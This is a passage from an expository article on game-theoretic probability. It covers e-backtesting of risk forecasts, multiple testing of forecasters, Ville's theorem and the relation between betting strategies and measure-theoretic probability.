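The heavy-tailed losses follow Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme losses than a normal distribution. A year has about 250 banking days, so 2,861 days is more than 11 years and 6,000 days is 24. Skeptic can detect a bank that halves its risk figures within months, but a bank that lowers them by 10% may go undetected for a decade or more. The lower threshold shortens the wait, but Ville's inequality then guarantees only that the chance of a false alarm is at most 29%, compared with 5%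 at a wealth of 20.

The error in the fourth row is small. For normal losses, the expected shortfall is only about 15% higher than the value-at-risk, so halving the gap between them understates the expected shortfall by about 6%. The fifth row is more worrying, because using a normal model is an easy mistake to make. That mistake understates the expected shortfall by about 23%, and Skeptic still needs five to nine years.

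A bank may also report its expected shortfall without a value-at-risk. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (October 2026) adapts the bets to allow for the missing figure and calculates how much this reduces the growth of Skeptic's wealth.

### Several forecasters at once

To compare more than two forecasters, *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) uses e-processes, including those of Choe and Ramdas, to maintain a set of the forecasters that could still be the best as data arrive. Its case studies compare forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and of wind gusts.

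Deciding which forecasters are wrong is a different problem. If Skeptic tests 200 forecasters and accuses the one he has made the most money against, he has to allow for the other 199 attempts. A safe correction is to divide his wealth against that forecaster by 200, so he needs a wealth of 4,000 to claim evidence of 20.

Vovk's *Multiple testing in game-theoretic probability* (2024) simulates a harder task. Each of 200 forecasters claims that his outcomes are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but for 100 of them the mean is actually −1. Each of 10,000 observations tests one forecaster chosen at random, so each forecaster is tested about 50 times. Skeptic wants to name all 100 wrong forecasters without a mistake.

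Skeptic's claim fails if at least one of the forecasters he accuses is right. If all the forecasters in a set are right, the average of his wealth against them is a fair account. He therefore takes the smallest average over all sets that include at least one of the accused. In the simulation this was about 60, although his wealth against most of the wrong forecasters was far larger. One lucky forecaster among the 100 wrong ones is enough to keep the figure low, because the smallest average combines Skeptic's modest wealth against that forecaster with his almost empty accounts against the 100 correct ones.

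If Skeptic is allowed one mistake, his evidence rises to about 107 million. His claim then fails only if at least two of the accused are right, so he can average the products of pairs of accounts instead of the accounts themselves. These products are fair because only one account changes in each round. Vovk warns that the figures depend heavily on the simulation's random numbers, so the improvement could be much larger or smaller in another run.

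## Agreement and disagreement with measure-theoretic probability

Skeptic can test a weather service that each day announces only the chance of rain the next day. In Kolmogorov's theory, we first need a measure that gives a probability to every event concerning the whole sequence of days. The two theories still mostly agree. Every betting strategy yields a theorem about measures, and many, but not all, theorems about measures yield a betting strategy.

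### What each theory takes as given

Kolmogorov's measure P gives a probability only to events in a chosen collection, the measurable events. P must be countably additive, which means that the probabilities of disjoint events add up even when the list of events is infinite. The chance of rain tomorrow, given the weather so far, then follows from P. In the game, the bets offered in each round come first, and the probabilities of longer-run events follow from what Skeptic can achieve with those bets. If there are too few bets to determine a single probability, we get an upper and a lower one.

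Frongillo uses a variation on the unfinished contest to show that one measure works for every payoff, but each payoff needs its own strategy. Alexa and Calen have now won one match each, two matches remain, and they split the $100 if they finish level. Fermat's weights are still 1/4 for each way the two matches can go, and they give Alexa a share of $50. Pascal's bystander needs a new strategy. He starts with $50 and stakes $25 on Alexa in each match, which leaves him with $100, $50 or nothing. (Frongillo writes that the bystander places no bet on the first match, but then he could never reach $100.)

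### Ville's theorem

When the null hypothesis is a single distribution P, Ville's theorem connects the two theories. An event A has probability zero under P exactly when some test martingale for P tends to infinity on every sequence in A.

One direction follows from Ville's inequality. If Skeptic's wealth passes every level whenever A happens, then P(A) ≤ α for every α > 0, so P(A) = 0.

For the other direction, suppose P(A) = 0. For each n, Skeptic can set an alarm that is certain to ring at some finite time if A happens, but has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ of ever ringing. With coin tosses, for instance, we can cover any event of probability zero with a list of opening sequences whose total probability is as small as we like, and the alarm rings when one of these sequences appears. For each n, Skeptic buys a ticket that pays 1 if the nth alarm ever rings. The tickets cost at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛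 + … = 1 in total, and he keeps any change. At any later time, a ticket is worth the probability that its alarm ever rings, given the outcomes so far, so the total value is a martingale under P. If A happens, every alarm rings and Skeptic's wealth grows without limit.

Suppose P describes a fair coin and A is the event that every toss lands heads. The nth alarm rings if the first n tosses are heads. After t heads, the first t tickets have paid 1 each and the rest are worth ½ + ¼ + … = 1, so Skeptic has t + 1. In effect, he bets one unit on heads at every toss. After ten heads he has 11, whereas staking everything each time would have given him 1,024, so the winning strategy that the proof guarantees can be far from the best one.

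The theorem also covers events that are merely improbable. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) states that P(A) is below ε exactly when some test martingale for P exceeds 1/ε on all of A.

### From a strategy to a theorem about measures

When Forecaster offers only some bets, we call a measure P consistent with the game if, given the past, no bet on offer has a positive expected gain under P. Skeptic's wealth divided by his starting capital is then a test supermartingale under P. If he starts with c and is sure to have at least 1 when A happens, P(A) can't exceed c. The upper probability of A is therefore at least P(A) for every consistent measure P.

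In the game for the strong law, Skeptic can buy or sell outcomes between −1 and 1 at price zero. The measures consistent with this game are those under which each outcome has mean zero given the past. They include fair coin tosses, price changes whose volatility depends on earlier changes, and an endless run of zeros. Skeptic has a single strategy that makes him infinitely rich whenever the average outcome fails to converge to zero. This strategy proves the strong law for all these measures, because it shows that the failure has probability zero under each.

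Expected values are defined only for measurable quantities, but nothing in the game requires Skeptic's stakes to depend measurably on the past. Shafer and Vovk dealt with this by checking that the strategy they used was measurable. Frongillo shows that if Skeptic can cover a measurable payoff X, he can do so with a measurable bet. If he starts with α and gains enough to cover X, he can throw away the surplus so that his gain is exactly X − α, which is measurable because X is.

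### The converse as a minimax question

To go from measures to strategies, Frongillo sets up a second game, in which Skeptic chooses a betting strategy and Reality chooses a measure for drawing the outcomes. Reality's payoff is the expected value of a ticket on A minus Skeptic's expected gain.

If Skeptic has to commit first, Reality can respond with the sequence that is worst for him, so the value of the game is what he needs to guarantee the ticket, the upper probability of A. If Reality has to commit first, she must choose a consistent measure. Otherwise some bet is profitable, and Skeptic can scale it up without limit. Against a consistent measure no bet helps him, and Reality's payoff is P(A). Since moving second is never a disadvantage,

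largest P(A) over consistent measures = value if Reality commits first ≤ value if Skeptic commits first = upper probability of A.

If Skeptic can't scale up his bets, the first equals sign becomes ≤. The two theories agree about A when the remaining inequality is an equality. This equality is the conclusion of a minimax theorem.

The two sides of the inequality are equal in the earlier example of two outcomes between 0 and 1, each with a price of 0.5. Skeptic needs a starting capital of 0.5 to guarantee the payoff of a ticket that pays 1 if the total is at least 1.5. This event has probability 0.5 under the measure that always sets the first outcome to 0.5 and makes the second 0 or 1 with equal probability.

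The payoff x³ illustrates how Skeptic's strategy and Reality's measure lead to the same price. Let x be between −1 and 1, and suppose a contract that pays x has a price of zero. If Skeptic starts with ¼ and buys ¾ of a contract, he finishes with ¼ + ¾x, which is never less than x³ and equals it only at x = 1 and x = −½. Reality's best measure uses just these two points, with probability ⅓ on 1 and ⅔ on −½. Its mean is zero, and the expected value of x³ is ⅓ − 1/12 = ¼. Skeptic's expected gain under this measure is zero, so he can't guarantee x³ if he starts with less than ¼.

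The main theorem of Frongillo's December 2025 working paper establishes this equality for any finite number of rounds and any bounded, Borel measurable payoff, though he warns that mistakes are likely. The bets in each round must be combinations of finitely many basic contracts with limited losses, and every outcome must have positive probability under some measure that makes them fair. The proof uses Pascal's method of working backward from the last round.

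The theorem turns known inequalities into claims about betting. For example, if Skeptic can buy outcomes between −1 and 1 at price zero, the upper probability that T of them add up to at least s is at most exp(−s²/2T). With 1,000 outcomes and a total of at least 100, the bound is about 0.7%. Shafer and Vovk already had an explicit strategy for this bound. Frongillo also translates a similar bound for sums of matrices. He proves that Skeptic has strategies that come arbitrarily close to it, but says it isn't clear what they are.

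### Why the measures must allow switching

The bets on offer can depend on what has happened so far, but not on which measure Reality is using. So, as in the test of exchangeability, bets that are fair under two measures stay fair if Reality switches from one to the other partway through. A set of measures can therefore be the consistent set for some game only if it is closed under such switching.

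The earlier null hypothesis of a coin that lands heads with probability either ¼ or ¾ is not closed in this way. Under either coin, two tosses give different results with probability 3/8. But if Forecaster has to offer bets one toss at a time that are fair or worse for Skeptic under both coins, he sells a ticket on heads for ¾ and a ticket on tails for ¾. Whatever the first toss shows, Skeptic then needs ¾ to buy a ticket on the opposite result. The upper probability of different results is therefore ¾, twice the probability under the original null. Reality can achieve ¾ by using the tails-heavy coin after a head and the heads-heavy coin after a tail.

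A theorem that holds only for independent draws therefore doesn't translate into a theorem about this kind of game. To translate, a theorem has to hold for martingales or for other processes that leave Reality similar freedom to react to the past.

### Where the two theories disagree

A limit theorem can hold for every consistent measure without converging at the same speed for all of them. Suppose Skeptic can trade x at price 0 and x² at price 1, and that each outcome is 1,000 or −1,000 with a probability of one in two million each, and otherwise 0. These outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1, so the sum of N of them, divided by √N, eventually has a nearly normal distribution. But after 1,000 rounds the sum is still exactly zero with a probability of about 99.9%. However large N is, nonzero outcomes are so rare under some consistent measure that the sum is still almost certainly zero after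 N rounds. Frongillo shows that Lindeberg's standard central limit theorem fails to carry over to the game for this reason. A version with a common bound on the size of the outcomes and an explicit bound on the error does carry over.

The disagreement can also appear in a single round. Suppose the outcome y lies between 0 and 1, and Forecaster buys and sells contracts that pay y at price zero. The only consistent measure puts all its probability on y = 0, so the probability that y is positive is 0. With no starting capital and no risk of loss, Skeptic can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 if y is at least 0.01 by taking 100 free contracts, and he can do the same for any other positive threshold. But to guarantee that payoff whenever y is positive, he needs starting capital of 1, because y could be so small that his contracts, however many he holds, pay almost nothing.

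The event that y is positive is the limit of the events that y is at least 1/n. Under a countably additive measure, the probabilities of these events must converge to the probability of their limit, but Skeptic's costs don't have to converge in this way. Frongillo proves that the two sides always agree on bounded, measurable payoffs if Reality may also use finitely additive measures, provided Skeptic can scale and combine his bets and none of them guarantees a profit. Under a finitely additive measure, probabilities have to add up only for finitely many disjoint events, so y can be positive with probability 1 even if, for every n, it has probability 0 of being at least 1/n. Frongillo concludes that the game in full generality is a finitely additive theory of probability.

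Shafer and Vovk exclude the example with an extra axiom, which requires the upper expectations of an increasing sequence of nonnegative payoffs to converge to the upper expectation of the limit. But this axiom doesn't guarantee agreement with measure-theoretic probability. Frongillo cites an example by Freddy Delbaen that satisfies all their axioms, although no countably additive measure makes the bets fair.

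For games that never end, it is not known in general whether the game-theoretic and measure-theoretic probabilities are equal. Shafer and Vovk proved that they are when Forecaster announces a full distribution in each round according to a fixed strategy, and also when each outcome has finitely many possible values and the bets satisfy the continuity axiom. The strong law for outcomes between −1 and 1 fits neither case, although its game-theoretic and measure-theoretic versions are both true. Frongillo conjectures that a broader theorem covers it.

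### Ville's theorem for many distributions

Enlarging the null to allow switching isn't always acceptable. A scientist who wants to test whether a single coin produced all the tosses would no longer be testing that hypothesis. *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (Ruf, Larsson and colleagues, 2022) therefore keeps the null as it is and lets Skeptic use e-processes. Even then, an event can have probability zero under every distribution in the null without any e-process becoming infinite on it.

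A simple example concerns an event of probability ½. Forecaster says that the data are either all zeros or zeros with a single 1, each with probability ½. He has fixed the position of the 1 but doesn't reveal it. Skeptic can't double his money, or make any profit at all, if no 1 ever appears. He would have to claim his winnings after some finite number of zeros, and if the 1's position is later than that, he would be certain to collect them whether or not it appears.

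Ruf and colleagues replace the largest probability with what they call the inverse capital measure. Its definition uses alarms that are certain to ring in finite time if A happens. Each alarm has a highest probability of ringing under any distribution in the null, and the inverse capital measure of A is the infimum of these probabilities over all such alarms. If the null contains only one distribution P, the measure equals P(A). For the all-zero sequence above, it is 1.

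The composite theorem is that the inverse capital measure of A is zero exactly when some e-process tends to infinity on A. The proof uses the alarms again. For each n, Skeptic sets an alarm whose probability of ever ringing is at most 2⁻ⁿ under every distribution in the null. He reports the number of alarms that have rung so far, rather than the value of the tickets as before, because each distribution implies a different value. Whenever he stops, the expected number is at most ½ + ¼ + … = 1 under every distribution, so his report is an e-process.

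The two quantities can be as far apart as 0 and 1. The average of independent draws from a Cauchy distribution doesn't converge, because the draws include such extreme values. If we replace values above a with a and values below −a with −a, the average converges to zero with probability 1. Suppose the null contains these truncated distributions for every a. Divergence of the average then has probability 0 under each of them, but its inverse capital measure is 1. For any fixed number of draws, if a is large enough, Skeptic is unlikely to see a truncated value, and until he sees one he can't tell the data from Cauchy data.

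If Skeptic could see the whole infinite sequence at once, the inverse capital measure would equal the largest probability, so the gap arises because Skeptic must act in finite time. Under a condition that controls extreme values across the whole null, Ruf and colleagues prove a strong law in which an e-process becomes infinite whenever the average fails to converge. They also show that no test supermartingale has this property.

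### A weather service with no joint distribution

A weather service bases its forecasts on information outside the record of forecasts and outcomes, and it never states a joint distribution for the weather on all future days. Kolmogorov's theory requires such a distribution to assign a probability to the event that the service's average error fails to go to zero.

According to Dawid's prequential principle, a test of a forecasting service should depend only on the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed, not on the strategy, if any, that produced the forecasts. Skeptic's wealth satisfies this principle automatically.

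Measures can satisfy it too, as *Prequential probability* (Vovk, 2009) shows for yes-or-no outcomes. A forecasting system is any rule that turns past outcomes into a forecast for tomorrow, and each system determines a distribution over sequences. Since we don't know which system the service uses, we take the largest probability that an event has under any of them. The event may concern the forecasts as well as the outcomes.

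Consider the event that, on at least one of two days, it rains after a forecast of 30% or less. The forecasting system that makes this event most probable announces 30% on both days, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Skeptic also needs 0.51 to guarantee the payoff of a ticket worth 1 if the event happens. He needs 0.3 after a dry first day, so after a first forecast of p ≤ 0.3 he needs p + 0.3(1 − p), which is at most 0.51.

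Vovk proves that the two numbers coincide for all analytic sets, which include the Borel sets and every event that anyone is likely to test. (Frongillo credits a minimax result for binary sequences to Vovk and Alexander Shen.) For an event that depends on finitely many days, the proof works backward as in the example. The forecast chosen for each day makes Skeptic's ticket as expensive as possible, or nearly so, and these forecasts form a forecasting system. Limiting arguments extend the result to the other analytic sets. The easy half, that Skeptic's cost is never below the largest probability, holds for every set. Skeptic's bets don't have to be checked for measurability, because once the system is fixed, his wealth after n days depends only on n yes-or-no outcomes.

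Vovk admits that his forecasting systems are unrealistic, because a meteorologist also knows about temperatures and winds. Allowing for this information would add systems, which could only raise the largest probability. But that probability already equals Skeptic's cost, which would remain an upper limit, so the result wouldn't change.

In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2024) considers a forecaster who does announce a joint distribution for all the remaining days, and replaces it every morning. In the textbook account, the forecaster would update it only on whether it rained the day before, but a real service such as the UK Met Office also receives data from weather stations around the globe. A joint distribution is hard even to write down, since it takes more than a billion numbers for 30 days of rain or no rain.

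Vovk also proves that, whatever positive distributions the forecaster announces on successive days, some larger probability model with hidden information would make them all correct conditional distributions and give that exact record a positive probability. Assuming that a probability measure lies behind the forecasts therefore rules nothing out.

### Does the game only reword measure theory?

The two theories agree so widely that a critic could say the game adds only a story about gamblers. Skeptic's wealth is a supermartingale, and his cost is often just the largest probability over a set of measures. For a single distribution this objection is nearly right, because Ville's theorem lets us translate statements about probability zero from either theory into the other.

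Frongillo favors the game-theoretic approach but thinks its defenders' common reply, that the game needs only a few prices while measure theory needs a probability for every event, is often unfair. Using only a few prices makes assumptions easier to see, but it doesn't always make them weaker. For example, the usual strong law for bounded outcomes assumes only that each outcome has mean zero given the past, so it also holds for a whole set of measures, although textbooks don't name that set.

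The reply about measurability is correct but matters mainly to people who write proofs. Forecaster can offer even odds on an event outside Kolmogorov's collection, which makes the event's upper and lower probabilities both ½, but nobody needs to bet on such events in practice. In a proof, working backward through the rounds takes only a few lines in the game. With measures, the largest conditional expectation may not be a Borel measurable function of the past, even for bets as simple as buying and selling y, so Frongillo needs a wider class of functions to complete his proof.

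A more substantial advantage of the game-theoretic approach is that it can provide explicit strategies. As Ruf and colleagues point out, the sequences that violate the strong law and those that violate the law of the iterated logarithm both have probability zero, but Skeptic needs different bets to exploit them. However, constructive proofs in general have this advantage. Measure-theoretic proofs sometimes construct martingales too, and a game-theoretic theorem proved through minimax duality does not provide a strategy.

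The weather service example is a better reason to keep the game. Skeptic's test and the measure-theoretic test give the same number, but Skeptic's test uses only what the service has published, while the measure-theoretic one refers to forecasting systems that the service may never have had.

Measure theory is better at stating hypotheses about a fixed but unknown mechanism, such as one coin that produces every toss. Bets offered round by round can't express such a hypothesis, so Skeptic has to play a separate game against each possible coin. Measure theory is also more convenient when we have a full distribution, because Fermat's weights give the value of any payoff without a new strategy. Its limit theorems, such as Lindeberg's, can cover cases that the game can't. It also has far more results to draw on. Frongillo could show that Skeptic can bet successfully on sums of matrices only because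 the bound for measures already existed to translate.
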